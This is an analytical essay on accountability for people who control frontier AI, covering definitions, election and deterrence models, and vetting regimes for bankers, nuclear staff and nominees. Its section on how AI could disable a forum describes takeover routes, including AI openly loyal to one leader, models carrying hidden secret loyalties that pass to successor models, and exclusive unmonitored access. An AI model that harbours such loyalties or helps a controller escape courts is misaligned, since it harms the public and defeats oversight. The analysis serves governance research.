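# Holding to account the people who control powerful AI, before and after they take power

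## What accountability means and who controls powerful AI

People who hold power are accountable when they must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. The idea comes from the study of governments and international organisations. It now applies to artificial intelligence because a few people decide what the most capable AI systems learn to do, who may use them and on what terms. A controller is a person, or a small group acting together, with the power to make these decisions. Many controllers run or govern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Others hold public office and buy or command what those companies make. Institutions have long used vetting, elections, selection by lot, audits, lawsuits and prosecution to examine powerful people.

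### The parts of the definition

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they owned. Subjects then answered to the king, whereas in modern usage authorities answer to citizens. The meaning has also become looser, and people often use the word for good government in general. Bovens therefore proposes a narrow definition that an observer can check against a real case.

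Accountability starts with an actor, either a person or an organisation, and a forum, the body to which the actor answers, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify what they did, whether formally, as with a summons, or informally, as with a press conference. The forum must be able to question the actor, dispute the answers and then pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences.

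Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because that possibility separates being held to account from just supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then press the minister.

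Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the main parts of this arrangement in Clause 61 of the Magna Carta of 1215, which predates the theory. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could report an offence to the king and claim redress. The twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which in practice meant with soldiers.

A forum can be complete for one kind of decision and weak for another. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's rulings on what people may post on its platforms. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), written by a founding member of the Board, explains that the Board's rulings on single cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. When the Board overturned Meta's removal of the Taiwanese authorities' anti-scam video, Meta reversed its decision.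 Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. The writer, who is not a neutral source, holds that this has not damaged the Board's independence, but it does create an opening for capture, in which a forum serves those it is meant to check.

### Transparency, responsibility, liability and prior restraint

A frontier developer that posts its safety test results on a website is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has the task of questioning the results. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it supplies forums with information. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of record-keeping inside AI companies. It calls for a named person on every consequential decision, but warns that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

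Responsibility here means a person's or company's own willingness to act well. A company can withdraw a promise that rests only on that willingness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in the 2023 to 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safety mechanisms, but it largely removed that promise in February 2026. Just Security quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

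Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to pay. A court found that Meta, as a company, had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act because its safety practices for children were insufficient. According to Bovens, courts often hold the organization responsible because they then don't have to work out which official did what, a difficulty he calls the problem of many hands. A company can therefore be liable even if the people who made the decision never explain it to anyone.

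Prior restraint is the power to block an act before it happens. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish it from accountability with two examples from the United States Constitution. The president's veto, part of the system of checks and balances, prevents a law from taking effect, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it judges conduct that has already occurred. Bovens draws the line less sharply, since he counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences of being held to account. A body with a veto may also demand reasons before using it, so one hearing can serve as both restraint and accountability.

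### Who has the right to ask

The definition does not specify which forum should have these powers. Grant and Keohane describe two models. In the delegation model, the people who entrusted someone with power have the right to hold them to account, while the participation model gives that right to the people affected by how the power is used. These can be very different groups. Under the delegation model, the World Bank answers to officials such as the US Treasury Secretary, because governments created and fund it, but under the participation model it answers to poor people in the countries where it lends.

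Someone with delegated power can be an agent or a trustee. An agent is supposed to do what the principal wants, and fails by departing from it. A trustee holds an office with duties and may use judgment, even unpopular judgment, as long as the decision lies within the office and serves its purpose. Heads of AI companies who describe themselves as guardians of a mission are claiming something like the position of a trustee, but the public never gave them that office.

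Both models are hard to apply to a company. Under the delegation model, shareholders delegate power to management, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when the firm gains at the expense of outsiders. The participation model sets no clear limit on who can take part. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. The same problem arises with an AI system that has users in most countries.

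Elections in a democracy largely avoid the conflict, because voters both delegate power to the government and live under its decisions. But this holds only for citizens, since foreigners affected by those decisions have no vote.

### Before, during and after

"Before" and "after" refer to the moment a person takes power. Ex ante accountability means scrutinizing the person and setting conditions on them before that moment. A continuing check operates while they hold power. Ex post accountability means examining and judging how they used power, and imposing any sanctions, after the conduct or after their term ends. It can therefore happen while the person is still in office, as when a court rules in March on what a serving minister did in January.

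Safety testing before a model's release comes early in the life of the product, but it is a continuing check on the company head, who already held power when ordering the training run and still holds it during the tests. A model could pass every test without anyone having asked whether that person should decide who uses it. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, records and staff, are also a continuing check. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both committed their companies to such access in September 2026.

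Strictly speaking, "ex ante accountability" looks like a contradiction. Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, and Grant and Keohane say its mechanisms always operate after the fact. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes much the same position but allows that a forum may monitor conduct as it happens.

The contradiction eases when the conduct being judged comes before the power. If a forum can question a candidate about past conduct and refuse them office, all the parts of Bovens's definition are present, because the conduct is over and only the power is still to come. Bovens also mentions parliamentary commissions that oblige ministers to justify their positions before they leave for a European meeting. Conditions set in advance, such as a duty to keep records, fit the definition less well. They are a form of control that gives a later forum a standard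 and some evidence. People who expect to be judged may also change what they do beforehand.

An official usually takes power on a clear date, but a founder may not. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and their power grew as the models did, with no appointment to mark when they began to control powerful AI. A check made before a founder takes power would need some other trigger, such as a public share offering or a large government contract.

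### Who the controllers are

| Controller | What they can order | Forums at present |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a frontier developer | A training run and its purpose; a release or a delay; access for chosen users | The board; regulators and courts where a law applies |
| Board members and main investors | The appointment or dismissal of the head (boards); the supply or refusal of money (investors) | For directors, whoever elects them, and courts; for investors, mainly their own backers |
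| Officials who buy or command AI | Contracts; the use of a model in an operation; the exclusion of a supplier | Superiors, legislatures, public auditors, courts |
| Heads of government | The use of AI across ministries, police and armed forces | Legislatures, courts and voters in a democracy; often no independent forum in an autocracy |

The table gives the formal position, but how much a forum can do depends on who its members are and what it may decide. Anthropic's filing for a public share offering in October 2026 gives an unusually detailed view of one company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the co-founders vote through an entity whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, intended to have five independent trustees, elects and removes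 a majority of the board.

The trust is the obvious candidate for a forum. However, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's authority depends partly on the consent of the people it checks.

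The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's power was meant to shield the company from investors, but it has also allowed a manager to help nominate directors. Founder control has precedents at other companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with arrangements at companies including the New York Times.

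Forums outside the company have less power to hold it to account. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They add that investors could penalize risk but more often reward speed. IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, which uses OpenAI as its example, goes further, arguing that directors appointed by a powerful corporation cannot provide the accountability the public needs.

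Officials' role in controlling powerful AI became visible in early 2026, when Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the US Department of Defense classified the company as a "supply chain risk". Just Security also notes that the military had by then used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Each side could damage the other, but neither had to explain itself to the other. Grant and Keohane would describe this as a constraint that comes from bargaining. The officials are instead accountable to their superiors, who answer to elected representatives, who answer to voters, and each of these groups can judge only what it learns about.

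Heads of government stand near the top of the chain. Leaders of powerful democracies answer to domestic institutions, but according to Grant and Keohane, the only consistent outside pressure on them comes from other states' opinion and their own reputation. Autocracies that don't depend on outside money are even harder to hold to account.

### Accountable people and accountable machines

Other researchers try to make AI systems themselves accountable. Kun applies the same parts of accountability to software. Someone delegates a task to an AI system, a forum asks for an explanation, discussion and judgment follow, and a sanction leads to an update of the system. One method, suited to systems that decide on loans, is to send pairs of testers who differ in only one respect and see whether they are treated differently. Kun still expects a responsible party, such as the developer, to answer the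 forum's questions.

Holding controllers to account addresses a different failure, in which an AI system may work exactly as ordered while the person giving the orders answers to nobody. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues endorse the rule but observe that it leaves open who controls the off switch and who decides to use it. Tests of an AI system can still yield evidence about a person. An examiner who found a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose, would have reason to ask who had put it there.

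### Two test cases

Two invented cases make the definition easier to apply.

In the private-access case, the head of a frontier developer has a new model that is stronger than anything on sale. She postpones its release and gives eight friends and business partners accounts with few restrictions. They use it to plan investments, draft legislation for allies, and search rivals' computer systems for weaknesses. The company's servers log every session, but only staff who report to her can read the logs. Some of these uses may be illegal, though giving them access may break no law. The board could dismiss her if it knew. Investors might know and approve, because the group's success raises the value of their shares. People outside the company have no way to question her about it.

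In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, and that access to the best models could become very limited.

In the automated-orders case, an elected head of government replaces much of the civil service and part of the army with AI systems that carry out instructions from her office. The laws, the courts and the date of the next election stay the same. Previously, an order to cut off benefits in an opposition region, or to break up a demonstration, passed through hundreds of people. Any of them could have asked for it in writing, refused, told a journalist or testified later. Now her office sends the order straight to the AI systems, and it takes effect within minutes.

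Unchanged laws may not be enough because, on Hadshar's argument, present checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour. Large undertakings have needed large workforces, such as the 130,000 people at the peak of the Manhattan Project, and leaders have had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. If AI does more of the work, fewer people will be involved in carrying out an order. That would ease Bovens's problem of many hands, since it would be easier to say who was responsible, but a forum would also find it harder to learn that anyone gave the order.

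## Why the timing of a check matters

A forum can get good conduct from a controller by choosing a person who would behave well anyway (selection) or by deterring bad conduct with the threat of punishment (sanction). Selection happens mostly before someone takes power, and sanctions follow conduct. Economists and political scientists have compared the two since the 1970s, mainly by studying elections. They generally assume that the forum will still be able to punish someone who misbehaves, but powerful AI puts that assumption in doubt.

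### Punishing bad conduct

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models voters who can control a politician only by threatening to vote him out. All the candidates are equally self-interested. Once elected, each wants to spend more public money than voters want, because contractors pass part of the excess back to him as campaign contributions, legal business or promises of a job. Voters set a limit on spending and re-elect only a politician who stays within it. He can either take as much as possible now and lose office, or take less and stay for another term.

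Let M be the most he could take in a year, s his official salary, w his pay outside politics, T the length of a term in years and r the rate at which he discounts the future. The lowest yearly takings to which voters can hold him are

M(1 − e^(−rT)) + (w − s)e^(−rT).

If voters set a stricter limit than this, he does better by taking M and leaving. Suppose, for example, that M is 100, his salary equals his outside pay and r is 5%. Voters can then hold him to about 18 a year with four-year terms and about 33 with eight-year terms. A higher salary lets them set a stricter limit, because he has more to lose. In his last term he takes the full 100, because he has no re-election to protect. Barro mentions, as a possible remedy, a pension or later appointment that depends on how he behaved in that term.

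In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) pointed out that the problem with last terms can affect earlier terms too. Voters who know that a term will be someone's last won't elect him to it. That makes the previous term his last in practice, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to the first. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that the contest has no known end, as with political parties that outlive their leaders.

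He also drops the assumption that voters can see what a politician does. They see only results, which depend on effort multiplied by circumstances, and they re-elect the politician if the results reach a certain bar. Suppose the bar is 10. If circumstances are worth 5, an effort of 2 is enough. If they are worth only 1, the politician needs an effort of 10, and may decide that the office isn't worth it and make no effort at all. A bar that is too high therefore leads incumbents to give up and exploit the office while they have it, while a low bar lets them stay in office with little effort. Incumbents also gain more from holding office when they can hide more of what they do.

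In Ferejohn's model, voters have leverage over an incumbent because other people want the job. A board that thinks only the founder can run the company has little of this leverage. Ferejohn also finds that an incumbent can play voters with different interests off against one another unless they agree to judge by a shared measure. The head of a frontier developer deals with investors, staff, customers and officials, who want different things and have no such agreement.

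*Political accountability under moral hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2025) suggests that the threat of removal should change over a career. In its model, first-term politicians are among the easiest to remove and the hardest-working, and good performance earns them more security. Founders who hold special voting shares have that security from the start, however they perform.

In both Barro's and Ferejohn's models, the incumbent cannot interfere with the vote itself. Barro states explicitly that the officeholder has no control over when elections happen, who may stand or how officials run them.

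### Choosing people who would behave well

Fearon's chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012, first printed in 1999) defines accountability more narrowly than Bovens does. One party must be obliged to act on another's behalf, and the other must have the power to sanction or reward it. In this sense, a chief executive is accountable to the board, and the board to the stockholders. The public is not part of either relationship.

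Fearon argues that voters mainly use elections to pick good people. If candidates differ in honesty or skill, a voter who looks ahead will choose whoever seems likely to do better next term. She may have threatened to vote out any official who delivers poor results, but on election day she has no reason to do so if she still thinks the official is better than the challenger. Past conduct still matters as evidence of what the official is like. Similarly, a company board may announce that it will fire any executive who breaks a safety rule, then keep one who did because it expects a successor to be worse.

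Selection and sanction can support each other, since an official who wants to look honest has a reason to behave honestly, but they can also conflict. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that stronger incentives to work hard may make it more difficult for voters to learn what politicians are like. When selfish and public-spirited officials all behave well because someone is watching, their records look alike. A company head's clean record under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of how she would behave without it.

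Sanctions can also lead officials to make worse decisions. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, find that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but may also lead them to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. Officials who never face re-election, such as judges, can be a better choice for some decisions, but selecting them well then matters more.

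The political theorist Jane Mansbridge gives the fullest defence of selection. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2009) contrasts a representative who acts well for fear of sanctions with one who already shares the voters' aims, and adds that real motives are always mixed. In her 2008 working paper, relying on selection requires a candidate who wants what the voters want and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. The more likely it is that their aims match, the more worthwhile it is to put effort into choosing the person rather than monitoring them afterwards. According to Mansbridge, this approach is efficient when the work is hard to monitor, requires flexibility and involves decisions that nobody can predict.

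Running a frontier developer fits that description of the work very well, but the conditions on the person are harder to meet. Nobody can have a verified record of using a new kind of power. Voters, shareholders and staff would also disagree about which aims a good controller should share. And selection requires someone else to choose the controller, whereas founders appoint themselves.

*Measuring representation*, a book chapter on the role of exclusion, disputes the selection model even for elected politicians. It objects that the model assumes democracy mainly requires getting the right people, with the right motives, into politics. With AI, it may be more urgent to keep a few people from gaining control. A country can live with several mediocre company heads more easily than with one who would turn AI systems against its courts.

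### Safety rules and lawsuits

Lawmakers face a similar choice between setting safety rules in advance and making people pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

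When a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, that is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A company that expects to pay for any damage can use what it knows to choose sensible precautions, where the regulator would have to guess. A frontier developer does know more about its models than outsiders do. But that knowledge gives no protection when the danger comes from the controller's own plans, as in the private-access case, where the company head knows exactly why she gave eight people accounts.

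If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, that is a reason to set rules in advance rather than rely on penalties afterwards. A company with $500 billion in assets that could cause $2 trillion of harm has a financial reason to guard against only the first $500 billion. A large developer could probably pay for a data leak, but no company could pay for the loss of constitutional government, and money wouldn't restore it. Courts can also imprison individuals, but there is a limit to that punishment too.

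Liability also works badly when the people responsible are likely to escape a lawsuit. This can happen with AI because victims may be scattered, the harm may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to trace it to its source. In the private-access case, people who lose money to the group's investments may never learn why, because they can't see the logs. A head of government may also have legal immunity.

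Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check every company, including the careful ones. This difference matters less for frontier developers than for motorists, because there are so few developers to check.

Shavell concluded that neither approach is adequate alone and that societies often do best to combine them. That seems right for the ordinary harms of AI products. The limits on what a defendant can pay and the chance of avoiding court matter much more in an attempt to escape control altogether. Shavell was also considering defendants who avoid a working court, whereas a controller of powerful AI might be able to stop the court from working.

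### A small model of deterrence

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A controller is considering an abuse that would bring her a benefit b. With probability q, the abuse itself disables the forum, for example by leaving a court with nobody to enforce its orders. If the forum survives, it imposes a sanction of size S with probability p. Her expected sanction is therefore p(1 − q)S, and it deters her only if this amount is greater than b.

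Let b = 10, S = 100 and p = 0.3.

| Chance q that the abuse disables the forum | Expected sanction | Is she deterred? | Sanction S needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Yes | More than 33 |
| 0.5 | 15 | Yes | More than 67 |
| 0.8 | 6 | No | More than 167 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | No | More than 667 |

If the forum punishes 30% of the abuses it survives, deterrence fails once q reaches two-thirds. Better detection can restore deterrence at somewhat higher values of q. At q = 0.8, the forum would have to punish more than half of the abuses it survives. From q = 0.9 upwards, even punishing all of them would not be enough, because the forum survives too rarely.

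A harsher penalty can restore deterrence, but it also gives someone who has already committed an abuse a stronger motive to attack the forum. Doubling S to 200 raises the expected sanction at q = 0.8 to 12, which is enough to deter abuse again. But if she finds a way to raise q from 0 to 0.8 after the abuse, she cuts her expected punishment by 48, compared with 24 when S is 100.

An early check can keep later punishment possible by lowering q directly. For example, if a rule about access to AI lowers q from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected sanction rises from 6 to 15 and the old penalty deters again.

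The model leaves out a lot. An abuse that brings down a court would probably be worth more than 10 to the person behind it, which makes deterrence even harder. But many people would never consider the abuse, whatever the odds, and selection is an attempt to find them.

### How AI could disable a forum

The most detailed account of what might raise q is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. It describes three ways in which AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as cyberattack, weapons design and political strategy could help a small group, or one person, seize a state.

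One is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader and replaces people who could have refused an order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The automated-orders case is a civilian version of this. A court there could still rule against the head of government, but she would control the systems that are supposed to carry out its ruling.

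Another is secret loyalty. A company head could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, until the army was using a loyal version. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. In April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become harder to find, especially if auditors have weaker AI than the company has or cannot see its training data. A secret loyalty would lower p while it stayed hidden, and raise q once someone used it.

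The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems, a more extreme version of the private-access case. If AI takes over AI research, fewer employees will need access, and a chief executive could demand to use the systems unmonitored, citing productivity or security. She could then search for weaknesses in military computer systems, plan a political campaign against her opponents or design weapons in secret. Outsiders might not know how capable her systems were, because at the time of the report no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

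These routes can reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access could use it to insert secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and an openly obedient AI workforce would do the work without human witnesses. The leader would not need to control a whole army either. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

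Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the analysis relies on scenarios and historical comparisons. Forethought says all three routes need AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Open and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies handing important work to AI. The report therefore gives reasons to expect q to rise but does not measure its current level.

### The argument for early checks

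The case for acting early has five premises.

1. Some controllers would use AI to escape accountability if they had a good opportunity.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could give them that opportunity.
3. A forum that has lost its power cannot punish anyone, so the threat of punishment won't deter them.
4. The resulting concentration of power could be very hard to reverse.
5. Some checks made in advance would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

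If all five hold, a society should not wait for an abuse before it acts.

The claim about controllers' motives is modest because it only has to be true of a few people. Forethought suggests that many of them may be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance. The claim about AI's abilities depends on future systems and on where governments deploy them. The model directly implies that a powerless forum cannot punish, though a foreign court or a rebuilt domestic one might still punish people later.

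This argument differs from the usual case for safety rules because a takeover might be irreversible. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that rivals helped to bring down past tyrannies. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with states that organised themselves differently. A single group that dominated the world would have no such rivals. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI systems to enforce a permanent division of resources, although Hadshar said it wasn't clear that this would be technically possible. A regime with AI workers would also have less to fear from strikes and from its own officials.

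Early action would be justified even if power of this kind did not last forever. If a forum took twenty years to recover, punishment would come too late for most of the people harmed and would barely deter a controller who discounts the future.

The premise about the cost and effect of early checks is the least certain, because it depends on how well particular checks work. Forethought recommends having safeguards in place before AI can give real help to a coup, which may be long after a company's founders took charge. Most of the measures it proposes, such as logging how staff use AI, sharing access among several groups and testing models for secret loyalties, would be continuing checks on people who are already in power. The argument supports acting before controllers can disable a forum. It gives less direct support to vetting them before they take office, which also requires predicting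 how they will behave.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to early checks is that they rest on guesses. A vetting panel has to judge what a person might do with technology that may not exist yet, whereas a court judges something that has already happened. Screening always makes errors, and the stakes make it harder to decide how many to accept. Suppose that a seizure of power does 10,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a candidate. It would then be better to refuse anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a successful seizure. Few candidates could prove they were safer than that, so the rule would exclude nearly everybody and wouldn't help anyone choose. This is a good reason to rely less on predictions about character and more on conditions that apply to every controller, such as shared access and records that the controller can't erase.

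Early checks can also entrench the people who are already in power. Established companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new ones, and a vetting rule for new company heads wouldn't apply to current ones. Forethought lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors as a way for a leading AI project to extend its lead, and it considers coups more likely when one project is far ahead. Entrenchment could also weaken accountability on Ferejohn's account, because voters' leverage depends on having someone else to choose. Regulators could reduce the problem by tying duties to the capability of a company's models, so that the duties apply to the strongest developers first and a founder can't avoid them by having started early.

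Whoever runs the check gains power as well. When Qureshi asked who watches the watchmen, Hadshar agreed that this was a real worry. Government oversight may make a coup by a company less likely while making it easier for officials to abuse their own position. A well-meaning company might also have hidden a way to switch off its models in case a government used them to seize power, and an audit for secret loyalties would remove it. The conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 shows that companies and governments can restrain each other, and that a government can punish a supplier for refusing. Splitting the work among several bodies, so that the one that investigates cannot also take control of the systems, should limit what any one of them can do.

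Some critics doubt that early safeguards would survive, because a leader who wants power could remove them first. Companies do drop safeguards, as Anthropic did when it withdrew most of its safety promise in February 2026. Forethought partly concedes the point but replies that a leader can't change every safeguard alone. A government that buys AI can't rewrite the supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Removing a safeguard also takes effort and may attract attention, which could be enough to stop an opportunist. A voluntary promise by one company lacks these protections. So does the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embedded evaluators, as long as the companies can withdraw it.

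A different criticism is that a sudden seizure may be the wrong thing to prepare for. Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, told Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In her example, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete by offering bigger state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

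The deterrence model fits this case badly because there is no single abuse to punish, and each step may be legal and even popular. Vetting might not help either, since it's possible that nobody involved started with bad intentions. Hadshar leans towards broader measures, such as providing AI tools that help people understand what is happening and giving several branches of government access to the best systems. She was unsure about priorities, though. When Qureshi pressed her, she agreed that deliberate efforts by powerful people were more worrying than impersonal trends. Both dangers call for checks that continue throughout a controller's time in power. With gradual change, a forum would also need to look at how much power a controller has gained, even if it finds no wrongdoing.

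## Vetting people before they take control

Vetting means examining a person before they take up a position. The examiner looks at the person's competence, record, conflicts of interest and character, and can usually refuse them or set conditions. Ancient Athens chose citizens by lot and examined them before they could serve. Modern states vet senior bankers, staff who work with nuclear weapons and many high officials.

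### Approval of senior bankers

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when public confidence in financial supervision was still low after the 2008 crisis. The regime determines which jobs it covers by what they involve. *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2018), a part of the Financial Services and Markets Act, defines a senior management function as managing any part of a firm's affairs that could have serious consequences for the firm or for other interests in the country. Managing includes taking part in decisions. A similar definition for frontier developers would cover a founder with a vague title who decides what a model is trained for.

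The firm first assesses the candidate's honesty, competence and finances, and asks former employers for references. It then applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or both, depending on the firm and the job. The regulator may interview the candidate, who can't start until it approves. A tribunal hears appeals.

Regulators almost never formally refuse an application. The Bank of England (2021), which includes the PRA, processed 6,323 applications in the regime's first five years and refused none, though firms withdrew about 7.5%. The FCA (2021) received 16,577 applications from 2016 to 2020 and refused three, while firms or candidates withdrew 1,101. It held 139 interviews in 2017, about one for every eleven applications, but only 132 in 2020, when it had more than four times as many applications. After approval, investigations are the main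 route to removal. The FCA opened 46 into current or former senior managers between March 2016 and early 2021, and closed 15 of them without action. It opened only one in the first ten months of 2024, according to figures that the law firm HSF Kramer obtained.

A withdrawal may mean that the regulator had doubts or that the candidate took another job. The European Central Bank (ECB) separates these cases more clearly in its "fit and proper" assessments for the largest euro-area banks. It examines experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, available time and what the candidate would add to the board as a whole. In 2025 banks notified it of 1,672 appointments, and assessments took 113 days on average. The ECB had concerns about roughly 41% of the people it assessed but attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to only about 9% of its decisions. Banks withdrew candidates after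 the ECB had raised serious doubts in 30 cases, under 2% of the year's notifications. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes annual report on banking supervisory activities in 2021* gives 52 such withdrawals for 2021 and 12 for 2019.

Closer questioning may stop more people. In 2018, the Central Bank of Ireland's staff took part in 74 assessments, and 18 candidates dropped out, usually around the time of an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Financial firms pull 18 top appointments amid Central Bank pressure*. The 74 were probably the harder cases, so we can't infer much from the dropout rate about applicants in general.

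A low refusal rate could mean that firms no longer put forward bad candidates, or that regulators approve nearly everyone with little scrutiny. We can't tell which from the figures, because nobody sees how a rejected candidate would have run the bank. Ministers have decided that the checks cost too much. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to let firms fill some senior posts after an internal check and only notify the regulator. A minority of respondents objected that a firm might approve unsuitable people under pressure from its own headquarters. That risk would be greater at an AI company whose founder controls the board.

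### Screening people who handle nuclear weapons

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people such as missile crews, bomber pilots, submarine commanders and technicians who maintain warheads. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official in the chain of command judges each candidate by reading the security investigation and personnel file, interviewing the candidate in person, and consulting a medical officer who has reviewed the health records. Candidates also take drug tests. Some people who work on nuclear command and control face random polygraph examinations.

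After certification, supervisors watch staff continuously, investigators repeat the security check every five years, and everyone in the programme must report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues. The certifying official can suspend someone immediately, for up to a year in total. To remove a person permanently, the official must give written reasons, and a more senior reviewing official must agree.

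This system removes far more people than the banking regulators do. Abrams (1991) found in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the programme decertified 5,128 of 119,625 people in 1975, or 4.3%, and 1,900 of 66,510 in 1990, or 2.9%. Drug abuse was the most common reason over the whole period, at 30% of cases. These figures cover people removed over a year, many of them for drug use or a poor attitude, so they don't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time.

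His account of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State is more troubling. Tommy Metcalf, a certified technician who would have helped to fire a submarine's missiles, murdered an elderly couple in July 1989. A Navy review of his records found nothing wrong with his screening. Six months later another certified technician, Shyam Drizpaul, killed two crewmates, a shop clerk and himself. People around Drizpaul knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Continuous observation depends on colleagues being willing to report what they see, and at an AI company those colleagues may owe their jobs and shares to the person they would have to report.

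Heavy inspection can also distract from the purpose of screening. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says that reviews in 2014 found the military's reliability programmes too complex and units concentrating on passing inspections. At the end of 2016 these programmes covered 47,067 people, including those who would carry out a nuclear strike. They did not cover the president, who alone can order one and whose vetting is left to voters. If AI systems replaced the people lower down, as in the automated-orders case, most of this screening would no longer apply to anyone.

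### Confirmation by a legislature

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent before a president's choices for the cabinet, the federal courts and many other posts can take office. The White House usually checks a possible nominee privately, and the FBI investigates their background. The nominee then discloses their finances and agrees with ethics officials on which assets to sell or which decisions to stay out of. A Senate committee sends written questions and normally holds a public hearing. The full Senate then decides by a simple majority.

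Unlike bank regulators, senators apply no fixed standard and can refuse a nominee for any reason. Even so, they voted down only nine cabinet nominees between 1789 and early 2025. The last was John Tower in 1989, after allegations about his drinking and his ties to defence contractors. Others withdrew when they saw they would lose. A hearing still has some value if the nominee is confirmed, because it puts promises on the public record that a later forum can use. But when the president's party controls the Senate, the senators judging a nominee often have strong reasons to support the president.

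Many other democracies have no binding vote on appointments. British ministers take office without a hearing. Parliamentary committees question candidates for some public posts, but the government can ignore the committees' opinions.

### Tests that AI leaders face now

The main laws on frontier AI do not require anyone to vet the head of a developer. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on companies, such as assessing risks or reporting serious incidents. The developers' own safety policies set tests for models but none for the person in charge. A board can investigate candidates before appointing them, but no outside body checks its conclusion.

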